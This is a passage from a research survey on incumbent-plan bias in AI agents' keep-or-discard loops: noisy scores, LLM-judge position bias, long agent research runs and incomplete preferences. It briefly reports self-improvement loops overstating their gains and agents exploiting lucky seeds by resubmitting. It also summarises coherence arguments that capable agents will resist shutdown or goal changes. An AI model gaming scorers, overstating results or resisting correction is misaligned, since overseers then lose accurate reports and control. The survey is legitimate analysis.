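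The two kinds of path dependence differ in what it takes to undo them. In Arthur's model, the leading technology's advantage is real and keeps growing, until a small subsidy for the other technology no longer changes the outcome. In the row of ten, plan 3 scores 6 however long the agent has held it, and proposing plan 9 once is enough to replace it. A coding agent may face both kinds. The more code it builds around a plan, the more that plan may be worth keeping, so on the tenth day the agent can reject a suggestion it would have accepted on the first.

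## Noisy and outdated scores

The proof that a keep-or-discard loop finds the best plan assumed exact scores that never change, which few scorers provide. The same training program gets slightly different results with different random seeds, and an agent that answers 14 of 16 test questions correctly might answer only 11 of the next 16. This noise can favor the current plan even if the acceptance rule simply prefers the higher score. The agent often scored that plan only once and adopted it partly because the score happened to be high.

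### Luck in the stored score

When someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that estimate tends to be too high, even if the estimation method is right on average. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves that the chosen option's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value. Compared with the truly best option, the chosen option has an estimate at least as high and a true value no higher. So the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate exceeds its own. The best option's excess is zero on average, so the chosen option's excess must average zero or more.

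The effect grows with the number of options. If the errors follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 with three equally good options and 1.54 with ten.

Now suppose an agent has scored ten equally good plans, all with a true value of 0, and stored the highest score, 1.54. A challenger arrives that is truly better by 0.5. Its measured score is 0.5 plus an error Z, so it wins with probability

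P(0.5 + Z > 1.54) = P(Z > 1.04) ≈ 15%.

If the agent measures both plans afresh, there are two errors, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The challenger now wins with probability

P(√2 × Z < 0.5) = P(Z < 0.35) ≈ 64%.

The 15% applies to a stored score of exactly 1.54. Averaged over all the scores that the luckiest of ten plans might get, the figure is about 18.5%. The stored score acts like an unintended margin of 1.54, because a challenger must be truly better by that much to have an even chance of replacing the current plan.

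The curse is weaker when the plans differ more. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an average excess of 0.54 for three options spaced one standard deviation apart, and 0.21 when the spacing is two. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05, so the curse is more persistent than first reported.

A lucky stored score does not by itself make the outcome path-dependent. If the agent measures each of the eleven plans once, it ends with the plan that scored highest whatever the order, and the better plan wins 18.5% of the time whether it comes first or last. The obvious fix for a lucky score, measuring both plans afresh for every comparison, can make the order matter. The better plan then wins 64% of the time if it comes last, but only about 1% of the time (0.64^10) if it comes first, because it has to win ten comparisons in a row.

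### Models that rewrite their own instructions

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) looked for the curse in loops where a language model rewrites its own instructions. In each round, the model writes four new versions, and the best one replaces the current one if it scores higher on a fixed set of questions. Hu and Tang also tested the resulting instructions on 600 questions that the loops never used. The loops' final scores were 13 to 20 percentage points too high when the fixed set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points too high when it had 256. In one experiment, the loops started from a competent instruction for classifying bank customers' queries. The average reported gain was 14.1 points, but the real gain was zero.

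It is less clear that inflated scores kept better instructions out, a possible effect that Hu and Tang call "lock-in". Challengers are scored on the same questions as the incumbent, so easy questions raise every score. Challengers are at a disadvantage only when the incumbent's score is inflated by luck specific to its wording. Hu and Tang did find a pattern consistent with lock-in. With 16 questions, the measured gains from replacing an already selected incumbent were overstated by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 points their model predicted for fresh questions. Having to beat an inflated score could explain the difference, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

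Drawing new questions every round didn't raise the final gain in the one setting where it was tried, although it should have removed any lock-in. Perhaps there was little lock-in to remove, since after the first round only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version. Stricter acceptance rules didn't help over whole runs either. On one task, requiring a statistically significant improvement lowered accuracy by 7 to 12 points compared with keeping whichever version scored higher.

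Hu and Tang cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7 by testing only the starting and current instructions on 64 reserved questions. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the budget of a 16-question loop.

### Measuring the incumbent again

Researchers who study evolution strategies have argued about this problem for decades. These methods randomly change a "parent" solution to produce "offspring". With one parent and one offspring at a time, they are keep-or-discard loops. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (Antipov, Doerr and Ivanova, 2024) gives the usual reason for measuring the parent again in every round, which is that the search can otherwise get stuck for a long time after one lucky score because all the offspring look worse.

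Arnold and Beyer, in *Local Performance of the (1 + 1)-ES in a Noisy Environment*, confirmed that a parent with a stored score becomes overvalued and that long periods of stagnation can follow. A common rule can make the stagnation worse, because it makes the changes smaller when few offspring succeed, and with an overvalued parent, smaller changes succeed even less often. In one of their runs with this rule, only two of the rounds after the 500th brought any real improvement.

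Even so, when each method used its best size of change, storing the score never gave less progress per round than measuring again, and under heavy noise it gave much more. The inflated score blocked offspring that only seemed better. But Arnold and Beyer calculated that the parent's score was more inflated than ideal, so measuring it again occasionally might beat doing so always or never. Measuring it again every round takes two evaluations instead of one, so an autoresearch agent that runs 100 experiments a night could test only 50 new versions.

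When an agent measures its current plan again, a good plan can get a low score by chance and be replaced by a worse one. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (Antipov and Doerr, 2024) tests this on the task of finding a string of 512 ones, where a string's score is the number of ones before its first zero. Before each measurement, noise flips one bit on average. The algorithm that stored the current string's score found the perfect string in all 128 runs. The algorithm that measured the current string again reached, on average, less than a tenth of the maximum score in the time allowed. Near the maximum, almost every change makes the string worse, so the new candidate is nearly always a worse string that can replace the current one after a single bad measurement. This task is unusually harsh because one wrong bit near the start removes almost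 the whole score.

The ten-plan example has a milder form of the same problem. A challenger that is truly worse by 0.5 beats the stored score of 1.54 only 2% of the time, but it beats the current plan 36% of the time if that plan is measured again. If nine in ten challengers are worse by 0.5 and the tenth is better by 0.5, an agent that measures both plans once per comparison will adopt a better plan in about 6% of rounds and a worse one in about 33%. Measuring again is therefore risky when most proposals are bad, as most of the later ones were in Hu and Tang's loops.

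More measurements reduce both dangers, but they take time. An agent needs about 22 fresh measurements of each plan to recognise an improvement of 0.5 with 95% reliability. At five minutes per training run, one comparison takes over three and a half hours.

### Giving the incumbent more tests

Programs that tune other programs allocate their measurements more selectively. *ParamILS* (Hutter, Hoos and colleagues, 2014) describes a method for configuring software such as CPLEX, a commercial optimisation package with about 80 settings. The speed of such software varies a lot from problem to problem, so one run reveals little. The main version of ParamILS always gives the incumbent at least as many test runs as any challenger, and it compares two configurations on the same problems with the same random seeds. A configuration that wins a comparison gets bonus runs, and it gets more of them the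 longer the search has gone without an improvement.

The extra runs reduce the effect of early luck. If a plan with a true value of 0 scores 1.54 on its first run, nine more runs will bring its average down to about 0.15. One bad result also does little harm to a good incumbent, because its old runs still count. Hutter and colleagues prove that the probability of finding the best configuration approaches one as the search continues, provided the average results converge on true performance. A small, fixed set of test problems doesn't meet that condition, however often the agent repeats them.

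SMAC, a later method from Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown's *Sequential Model-Based Optimization for General Algorithm Configuration*, gives the incumbent one more run before each comparison, up to a limit of 2,000. The challenger then gets one run, two more, four more and so on, and drops out as soon as it looks worse on the problems both have tried. To take over, it must match the incumbent's number of runs and do at least as well, so it wins ties. SMAC may reject a bad challenger after only one run, but a challenger needs 64 runs to replace an incumbent that has had 64.

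This gives the incumbent a more accurate score, but the incumbent can keep its place after a bad run, while a challenger that does badly on its first run is rejected. With independent errors, a challenger that is truly better by 0.5 would fail that first check 36% of the time. Running both configurations on the same problems and seeds lowers this risk, since a hard problem slows both.

Some AI research agents instead test the challenger more. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a system in which teams of agents run experiments, a new program replaces the current "champion" immediately if it beats it by more than two standard deviations of the noise. If the gain is smaller, the new program is run a second time, and both runs must beat the champion. This protects against lucky challengers, but it also makes a champion with a lucky score harder to remove. With a stored score of 1.54, a better challenger's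 chance of replacing the champion would fall from 15% to about 2%. The real effect is probably smaller, because a champion that had to pass the same test would usually have a less inflated score.

### When the conditions change

Extra runs don't help if they were done before conditions changed. Suppose the longer session passed 95 of 100 tests last week, and a colleague has since added security checks that make five more tests fail for either login fix. Renewal at every click would have passed 98 tests last week. It now passes 93, which is below the stored 95, although it is still the better fix because the longer session would now pass only 90. If the colleague had made the tests easier instead, the stored score would have favoured renewal.

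When conditions change, the agent has to test its current plan again and discard the old results. If it averages the old and new results, a long record of outdated runs will outweigh the new one. Stored scores can also mislead an agent that moves from small training runs to large ones, or one whose user has changed the goal.

### Language models as scorers

When an agent has no test to run, it can ask a language model which of two plans is better. If it makes a new comparison each time, it doesn't carry forward a score that was too high by chance, as it could if it stored a score out of ten for each plan. But the model's answer can depend on which plan comes first in the prompt.

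Some models still often change their verdict when the order of the options is swapped. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When they had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed from 24% of verdicts for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for the older Llama 3 8B.

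Many stronger models show much less position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures how far the first option's share of wins is from 50%. The gap was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 but 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B, so one position won 69% of the time. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no position bias in any of the five 2026 language models it tested as judges. The problem now seems to be mainly in older and smaller models, which are also the cheap ones a designer might choose for thousands of comparisons. But an even split of wins doesn't prove that a judge is consistent, because the judge could favour the first option in some pairs and the second in others.

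The direction of the bias varies too. Earlier studies mostly found that judges favoured the first option. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second. Of the 908 pairs where order affected its verdict, it chose the second option both times in 794 and the first both times in one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second option in that study, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favoured the first in 21 of 29 questions. A designer can't safely assume that a model's bias on one task will hold on another.

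These results concern position, which is different from being the existing option. Position helps the incumbent only if the scaffold always lists it in the place the judge prefers. If the incumbent always comes first and the judge picks the first of two equal plans 69% of the time, the incumbent survives 69% of those comparisons. With a judge that prefers the second option, the same layout makes the agent switch too readily. (A model may also favour its own writing wherever it appears.)

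Asking the judge twice, with the order of the plans swapped, shows when its verdict depends on the order, but the agent still needs a rule for conflicting verdicts. If the agent keeps its current plan whenever the verdicts conflict, the current plan gains an advantage. For example, if the verdicts conflict on 53% of pairs and the judge prefers the new plan in half of the rest, the agent keeps its current plan about 76% of the time, even though the judge shows no preference for it. Tossing a coin when the verdicts conflict would remove that advantage but cause some pointless switches.

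Order effects are strongest when the two options are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons behind most measured inconsistency often matter least for getting an overall ranking right. Similarly, when an agent repeatedly compares plans, choosing the slightly worse of two similar plans once does little harm. But if the layout consistently favours the current plan, a new plan has to be better by some margin to replace it, which can block a series of small improvements.

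## Keep-or-discard loops in long research runs

In theory, a keep-or-discard loop can get stuck. Safdar and Saadeldin documented an AI agent running one for ten weeks. A single language model handled every research task, from proposing experiments to interpreting the results. It submitted about 150 training jobs, which took 2,400 GPU-hours in total, and tested more than 100 hypotheses one after another.

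The agent had to design an unusual image classifier. Most vision transformers use attention to relate different places in an image, but this one could use it only to relate *channels*, the features that the network computes across the whole image. Safdar and Saadeldin chose the problem partly because the agent couldn't rely on published recipes. The agent followed a commit-or-discard rule, keeping a change only if it beat the current "champion".

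People stepped in mainly between phases.

| Phase | Data set | What people changed at the start | Hypotheses | Accepted | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CIFAR-10 | Wrote the research brief | 42 | 36% | 95.10% |
| 1b | CIFAR-10 | Gave access to research papers and explicitly permitted code changes | 25 | 38% | 96.59% |
| 2 | CIFAR-100 | Allowed a larger model and chose a harder data set | 32 | 32% | 83.37% |
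| 3 | ImageNet-1K | Chose a much larger data set and required bold structural ideas | 18 | 11% | 77.91% |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by 26.92 percentage points. The first hypothesis, which added a feedforward layer (a standard component of transformers), accounted for 21.41 of them, or about 80%. That share understates the value of the later changes, because few points were left to gain. The first change cut the error rate from 30.3% to 8.9%, and the later ones together cut it to 3.4%. The share also depends on the order of the changes. When the agent tried removing the feedforward layer in its 39th hypothesis, accuracy fell by only 1.07 points, apparently because other changes now provided much of the same benefit.

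The agent accepted nine of its first 13 hypotheses but only six of the next 29. Those six gained an average of 0.17 points, or 17 images in 10,000. The brief suggested checking how much results varied between random seeds, but the agent never proposed it, and some of these small gains may have been luck.

In phases 2 and 3, every hypothesis extended the current champion. The agent never returned to a discarded branch, even when progress had stalled for a long time. Near the end of the run, it accepted an approximation of attention that needed less compute and gained 0.26 points, then proposed five variations on it, all of which failed. While working through these, it wrote in its log that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but then proposed another variation. Its sixth proposal was different, but it crashed, and it still lost to the champion after the agent fixed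 the bug and ran it again. Safdar and Saadeldin then ended the run.

Some earlier decisions also went out of date. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, lowered accuracy by 0.68 points on CIFAR-10 but raised it by 0.77 on CIFAR-100 with the larger model. Removing drop-path, which skips random parts of the network during training, first raised accuracy by 0.46 points and later lowered it by 0.60. Label smoothing also went from harmful to helpful, though by smaller amounts. The agent carried its old settings into the new phase and tested them again only after people told it to. The loop compares a change with the champion once, so an accepted change, like a stored score, can remain after the conditions that justified it have changed.

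### The workflow or the model?

Safdar and Saadeldin ask why the agent preferred small changes. This preference comes from the proposer, so it isn't incumbent-plan bias. But the loop does put bold designs at a disadvantage. A new design often needs several rounds of tuning before it can beat one that is already well tuned, but the loop discards the new design after one round.

They attribute most of the preference to the workflow, which allowed only one champion and one experiment at a time and told the agent to build on the champion. They have three pieces of evidence:

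- The share of hypotheses that changed code, and not just settings, rose from 5% in phase 1 to 76% in phase 1b, although the model was the same.
- The agent sometimes wrote that it would return to an earlier branch if progress stalled, but the loop had no step for doing so.
- It retried methods that had failed on an earlier data set, once people had moved it to a new one.

They attribute two other habits to the model. After a bold idea failed, the agent proposed several cautious ones in a row, even when its instructions allowed another bold one. When it searched the literature, it kept returning to the same well-known papers.

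The evidence for the workflow's influence is weaker than the jump from 5% to 76% suggests. Between the two phases, people gave the agent access to papers, permitted code changes and asked for ideas grounded in the literature, all at once. Part of the jump may reflect only the permission to change code. More importantly, the acceptance rule stayed the same for all ten weeks, so the run provides no evidence of what a different rule would have done. Safdar and Saadeldin acknowledge that they studied one run of one agent on one problem, and that their division between workflow and model is a judgement rather than the result of a controlled experiment.

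The intervention did help the agent out of its slump. The agent accepted 38% of its proposals in phase 1b, up from 21% over the previous 29 hypotheses, and cut the remaining errors by 30%.

When left alone, the agent kept returning to its champion, but it looked elsewhere when people firmly instructed it to. The original brief listed sparse attention and state-space models among its possible directions, and the agent pursued neither. Before phase 3, people required bold structural hypotheses and gave five examples, including these two. The agent then tried versions of all five.

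### Eight runs of the same agent

Demonstrating path dependence requires comparing where different runs end. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, ran the same agent eight times on a programming-contest problem. Each run began with the same model and an empty workspace, but their best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0. The gaps remained wide after much more computation. Another language model judged how similar the submitted programs were, and most runs stayed close to one type of solution, which Cai and colleagues call an "idea basin".

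Each agent could edit its program freely and submit it as often as it liked, and nothing restored the best version after a failure, so the agents weren't running a strict keep-or-discard loop. Most still settled on one approach, so removing the acceptance rule does not by itself prevent this.

The paper is named after its remedy, which has two parts. Forking makes four copies of the agent, lets each work independently for a while, and continues with the most successful one. Flushing erases the conversation but keeps all the files. Cai and colleagues tested the two parts separately on 11 tasks, with the same model and the same total budget. They rescaled the scores on each task so the worst result counted as 0 and the best as 1.

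| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| One continuous run | 0.45 |
| Flushing only | 0.55 |
| Forking only | 0.57 |
| Both | 0.71 |

Doing both closed nearly half the gap between a typical run and the best result. Flushing is the more surprising of the two, because it removes information from the agent and doesn't compare plans. The improvement suggests that some of the lock-in came from the agent's earlier reasoning still in its context. A ReAct-style agent could get stuck the same way, even though it doesn't compare plans by score.

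On the full set of 13 tasks, the combined method also reduced the typical spread between runs from 0.26 to 0.16, while picking the best of four shorter, independent runs reduced it only to 0.21. The combined method had the highest average on every task except one in cryptanalysis, where a single continuous run did better. Starting four fresh conversations takes budget away from the leading attempt, and on that task the leading attempt may have been worth continuing.

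### Changing the search but not the model

Safdar and Saadeldin suggest letting an agent keep several champions, occasionally return to discarded branches, and try a bold idea after a set number of experiments. They tested none of these changes, but other researchers have tested similar ones.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a coding agent that rewrites its own program. Every version that can still edit code goes into an archive. The agent can build the next version from any of these, but it favours those that score well and have few descendants. The researchers ran 80 rounds of rewriting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored the results on two sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench and Polyglot, and tried other ways of choosing which version to modify.

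| Version the agent modifies next | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original agent) | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Always the latest | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always the best so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Any version in the archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The agent that always modifies the best version is the closest match to a keep-or-discard loop. The agent in the latest-version row is a poor match because it builds on a change even if the change made things worse. On both benchmarks, the best-version agent achieved about two-thirds of the archive agent's improvement, so the remaining third came from using a less greedy rule. The sample is small, since the eight-point difference on Polyglot is four tasks out of 50. But Zhang and colleagues ran the archive version three times on Polyglot, and it averaged 40.7%.

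The archive helped produce the best SWE-bench agent by keeping two of its ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, that scored lower than the versions they came from. A keep-or-discard loop would have discarded both, and later agents could not have built improvements on them.

In *GEAR*, Jeddi, Le and colleagues (2026) replaced the single incumbent in Karpathy's autoresearch with a small population of programs. Where possible, the population includes one program that uses little memory and one that differs from the rest, even if it scores slightly worse. They tested three versions on Karpathy's task, all using Claude Opus 4.7. After 100 experiments, all three had beaten the original loop, which settled early at a local optimum. One version changed only the agent's written instructions and had the model manage the population itself. The same model that stalled under Karpathy's instructions could therefore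 keep improving under different ones.

### When the search strategy hardly matters

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) found no gain from changing only an agent's search strategy, which chooses the program to work on next. The experiments separate this strategy from the *operators*, the prompts and procedures that the model uses to draft, debug and improve programs. They measured how often each agent would have won a medal in 22 machine-learning competitions.

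Toledo and colleagues began with AIDE, which usually improves its best program so far. They kept its operators but replaced its greedy strategy with evolutionary search, and then with Monte Carlo tree search, which favours programs that have done well but gives a bonus to those it has rarely explored. Neither did better than the greedy strategy. They then wrote new operators. For example, when the model was about to improve a program, they showed it only earlier attempts to improve that same program, which encouraged it to try something different. The new operators raised the greedy agent's medal rate from 39.8% to 45.5%. Switching that agent to tree search then raised the rate only to 47%.

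As on the travelling salesman problem, improving the proposals helped more than making the search less greedy. If the model keeps suggesting similar programs, a better strategy for choosing among them can't help much.

The greedy agents had a different weakness in that misleading scores hurt them more than the others. All the agents chose programs by their scores on validation data, which didn't perfectly predict the final test scores. When Toledo and colleagues let the agents search and choose by test score instead, medal rates rose by 15 to 17 points for the greedy agents and by 9 to 12 for the tree and evolutionary agents. The tree and evolutionary agents got the whole gain even when test scores were used only for the final choice, because they had already found good programs but failed to pick them. The greedy agents got only part of the gain this way, because misleading scores had also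 led them to work on the wrong programs.

Zou and colleagues compared six research agents on 18 tasks, running each with GPT-5.4 and 100 experiments per run. Autoresearch, the simplest, had an average improvement of 0.192 on their scale, close to the 0.193 of the best agent, The AI Scientist's tree search. Toledo and colleagues' tree-search agent tied for last at 0.132. However, Zou and colleagues had replaced each agent's own code editor and removed its other extra parts, which may have removed much of that agent's advantage.

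Despite the near tie for first place, results differed greatly between tasks. On one, autoresearch improved the score by 0.003 and The AI Scientist by 0.113. On another, autoresearch gained 0.575 and OpenEvolve, which keeps a population of programs, gained 0.032. Zou and colleagues then sorted the tasks by how often small changes helped. Autoresearch came first where such improvements were common and sixth where they were rare.

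They used this pattern to design an agent that starts out exactly like autoresearch. After a certain number of experiments without progress, it branches from several of its best programs so far. Its average was 0.208, about 8% better than autoresearch. The gain is modest and comes from three runs per task, and results often varied widely between runs. Still, it suggests that designers can keep the simple loop, which works well until it stalls.

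Variety alone doesn't seem to help. Zou and colleagues found that agents that explored more diverse solutions tended to do better in an October 2025 version of the benchmark, which had only eight tasks. But in the larger version, the number of distinct kinds of solution was almost uncorrelated with the result. Agents did slightly better if they moved far from the starting program and mostly in a consistent direction.

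Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested methods that don't build on a current best program. The simplest is best-of-n sampling. Another shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran, without favoring the better ones. On nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem, best-of-n sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, a much more elaborate evolutionary system, on four problems, and the random-selection method did so on six.

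Restating the problem helped more than changing the search method. On one of the nine problems, all the methods lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers restated that problem to let the programs search a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482. No search method can find a solution that the problem's formulation excludes, so an agent can look stuck when the formulation is what limits it.

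### Giving parallel agents different directions

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether agents working in parallel do better if each starts in a different direction. They ran two teams of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents on the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The agents worked separately but shared their findings and code. The researchers gave each agent in one team its own broad research direction and let the agents in the other team choose for themselves.

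The team with assigned directions improved faster and ended with a better result. The other team soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the strong model learn from its own predictions. Nine agents with the same model and a shared record of results can behave much like one agent with one incumbent. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) cites other research that supports this. In that research, agents of the same kind stopped adding much because their outputs were so similar, and teams on short budgets often failed to beat a strong single agent.

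The assigned directions were deliberately vague. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the agents did much worse. Many of the ideas were similar, and others sounded good but failed in practice. The agents also did worse with a fixed sequence of research steps than with no set workflow. Both findings come from development runs that the researchers did not repeat at full scale. Even the main comparison involved only one team of each kind. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them exploit lucky random seeds.

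Wen and colleagues also doubt that evolutionary search is the right remedy. If an idea scores badly because its training run became unstable, a search based only on the score may abandon the whole approach. An agent that reads the training log can fix the settings and try again. The same objection applies to a keep-or-discard loop that tries each idea only once.

### How much a different rule can fix

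Changing the search without changing the model removed between almost none and about half of the lock-in. The upper figure is generous because it treats the whole shortfall from the best result as lock-in, when some of it may be luck, and because it includes the effect of clearing the conversation, which doesn't change the acceptance rule. The most direct test of the rule is probably the Darwin Gödel Machine's, in which a strictly greedy choice of parent lost about a third of the possible improvement.

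The small effects have a common explanation. A different acceptance rule helps when the model has already produced something worth keeping that the greedy loop would discard. It can't help much if small improvements are still plentiful, or if the model proposes the same kind of idea wherever it starts. For premise 2, this means the starting point and early steps can matter a great deal in long runs, but the acceptance rule is only one reason.

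## Plans that cannot be ranked

An agent can rank any two plans if it gives each a single score, even a noisy one. But many choices between plans involve several criteria and no agreed way to combine them. Suppose the coding agent rates two designs for the login repair out of ten for speed and safety. Plan A scores 5 for speed and 5 for safety, while plan B scores 7 for speed and 3 for safety. Unless someone decides how much safety a point of speed is worth, the agent may have no preference between them. It still needs a rule for what to do if it finds B while working on A.

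### Telling a gap from a tie

Standard decision theory assumes *completeness*, the axiom that for any two options X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or likes Y at least as much as X. If both are true, the agent is indifferent. If neither is true, the agent's preferences are *incomplete*, and it has what Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, calls a preferential gap.

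An indifferent agent and an agent with a preferential gap might both pick X one day and Y the next, so those choices alone don't tell them apart. Thornley's test is to make one option slightly better. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gains a dollar, but someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against their long-lost wedding album may still be unable to rank them when the egg comes with a dollar.

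Making an option slightly worse also shows that A and B are not tied. Let A-minus be a version of A that scores (5, 4). An agent that cares about both criteria prefers A to A-minus, so if A and B were tied, it would also prefer B to A-minus. But B is still faster and less safe than A-minus, so the agent has no more reason to choose B than it had before.

Uncertainty can produce gaps as well. Bewley, in *Knightian Decision Theory*, drops completeness from a standard theory of choice in order to capture the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they don't. An agent of this kind considers a range of probabilities and prefers one plan to another only if it does better under all of them. Say B is worth 2 points more than A in normal use but loses 40 if someone attacks the site. With a probability p of an attack, B's advantage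 is

2 − 40p.

If the agent knows only that p is between 1% and 10%, B's advantage could be anything from 1.6 to −2, so the agent can't rank the plans. It still can't rank them if A's value rises by half a point.

Bewley adds an "inertia assumption", which says that an agent leaves its status quo only for an alternative it prefers. An agent with plan A would therefore keep A until it could rule out every p of 5% or more. An agent with plan B and the same information would keep B.

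### A model of choice with an incumbent

Masatlioglu and Ok (2013), in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, reach a similar rule from assumptions about behaviour, improving on the model in their earlier *Rational choice with status quo bias* (2005). For a finite set of options, they need three axioms:

- As long as the status quo stays the same, removing options that the agent didn't choose doesn't change its choice.
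- The agent leaves its status quo only for something it would strictly prefer if it had no status quo. An option that it would choose over some other status quo is also the only one it chooses when that option is itself the status quo.
- A status quo that is worse than everything else on offer has no effect. Someone choosing between jobs in Boston and San Diego, with homelessness as the default, just compares the jobs.

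Masatlioglu and Ok prove that an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when it behaves as if it had a list of criteria u₁, …, uₖ and used them in the following way. With no status quo, it picks the option with the highest total. With a status quo x, it picks the option y that

maximises u₁(y) + … + uₖ(y), subject to uᵢ(y) ≥ uᵢ(x) for every i.

The agent first rejects every option that does worse than the status quo on any criterion, then chooses the best of what remains.

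Suppose the criteria that the theorem infers from the agent's choices are speed and safety. An agent with plan A refuses a plan that scores (10, 4), although it would have chosen that plan over A if it had started with no plan. This is incumbent-plan bias, because the refused plan has the higher total by the agent's own scoring. Bewley's agent has no such total, so it is hard to say that it favours its current plan beyond the plan's merit. Behavioural economists usually explain why people stick with the status quo by letting preferences change with what a person owns. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, makes the related point that fixed preferences can also explain it if they are incomplete.

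The rule in Masatlioglu and Ok's model blocks more alternatives for some current plans than for others. Suppose each score is a whole number from 1 to 10. An agent with plan A, at (5, 5), refuses 20 of the 55 possible plans with a higher total. If its plan instead scores (10, 1), it refuses 36 of the 45 plans with a higher total, including one that scores (9, 10). The lopsided plan is harder to replace because the agent refuses any slower plan.

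In one of Masatlioglu and Ok's examples, a consumer follows a more lenient rule and accepts losing up to a fixed amount of each good, as long as overall utility doesn't fall. A coding agent could similarly accept losing one point on either criterion. It would then swap A for a plan at (7, 4), and later swap that for one at (9, 3), which it would have refused at the start. Because the agent measures each loss from its current plan, small losses can add up to a large one.

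### Swapping, keeping and remembering

An agent that can't rank plans A and B might swap one for the other whenever someone suggests it. It could start with A, swap to B, and then be offered A-minus, which is worse than A. It can't rank B and A-minus either, so it would swap again and end up with a worse plan than it started with. Philosophers call such a sequence a *money pump*, because a trader could charge the agent for going through it. Thornley discusses this version, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997.

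Keeping the current plan until a better one appears prevents the loss. Thornley proposes a policy that also prevents it. The agent may switch between plans it cannot rank, but it never takes a plan that is worse than one it has already turned down. The table shows which plan the agent ends up with under each procedure.

| Starting plan and later offers | Always swap if unranked | Keep the incumbent if unranked | Swap, but remember rejected plans |
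|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then A-minus | A-minus | A | B |
| B, then A-minus, then A | A | B | A |
| A-minus, then B, then A | A | A | A |

An agent that keeps its current plan until another beats it has a guarantee much like the one for the running maximum. One plan beats another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Under this rule, no plan the agent has seen beats its final plan. Each replacement beats the plan before it, so the final plan beats every plan the agent held earlier. And if the agent turned down X while it held Y, then X didn't beat Y, so X can't beat any plan that later replaced Y.

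The guarantee doesn't determine which unbeaten plan the agent ends with. The first two rows contain the same three plans, but the agent that keeps its current plan ends with A in one and B in the other. This path dependence occurs even without a limited proposer or a noisy score. In *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, Handfield still regards keeping the status quo as a reasonable heuristic when a person can't compare the values of the options.

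Thornley's policy also prevents the agent from ending with a plan worse than one it rejected. Thornley shows that following the policy never requires acting against a preference, provided the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee both the offers and its own later choices. If the agent can always keep its current plan, a record of the plans it has rejected and their scores can replace this foresight. Many research agents already keep such a record.

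This policy differs from a preference for B over A-minus. In the second row, an agent that starts with B and has never rejected A swaps B for A-minus.

### The dispute over subagents

AI safety researchers care about these procedures because of coherence arguments. According to these arguments, an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes end up worse off by its own standards, capable agents will avoid this, and so capable agents will maximise expected utility. Proponents often add that such agents will tend to acquire resources and to resist being shut down or having their goals changed. An agent that has incomplete preferences and can't be money-pumped is a counterexample to the first premise.

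Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, describes an agent that likes pepperoni pizza and mushroom pizza better than plain, but won't trade either for the other. Wentworth models it as a committee of two subagents, one wanting pepperoni and the other mushrooms, each with a veto over any trade. More generally, Wentworth argues that if there are finitely many options and the agent's preferences contain no cycles, a committee like this can represent them, with each member maximising its own utility. If plan A is faster and plan B is safer, or the reverse, a committee with one member for speed and one for safety would keep A when offered B.

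Wentworth also uses the committee to model preferences that depend on history. Someone might prefer New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. The model treats "New York via Washington" and "New York via Philadelphia" as different states. No trade leads from one to the other, so the agent stays in whichever state it reached. An AI agent that reached the same plan by two routes, with different transcripts, could be in a similar position.

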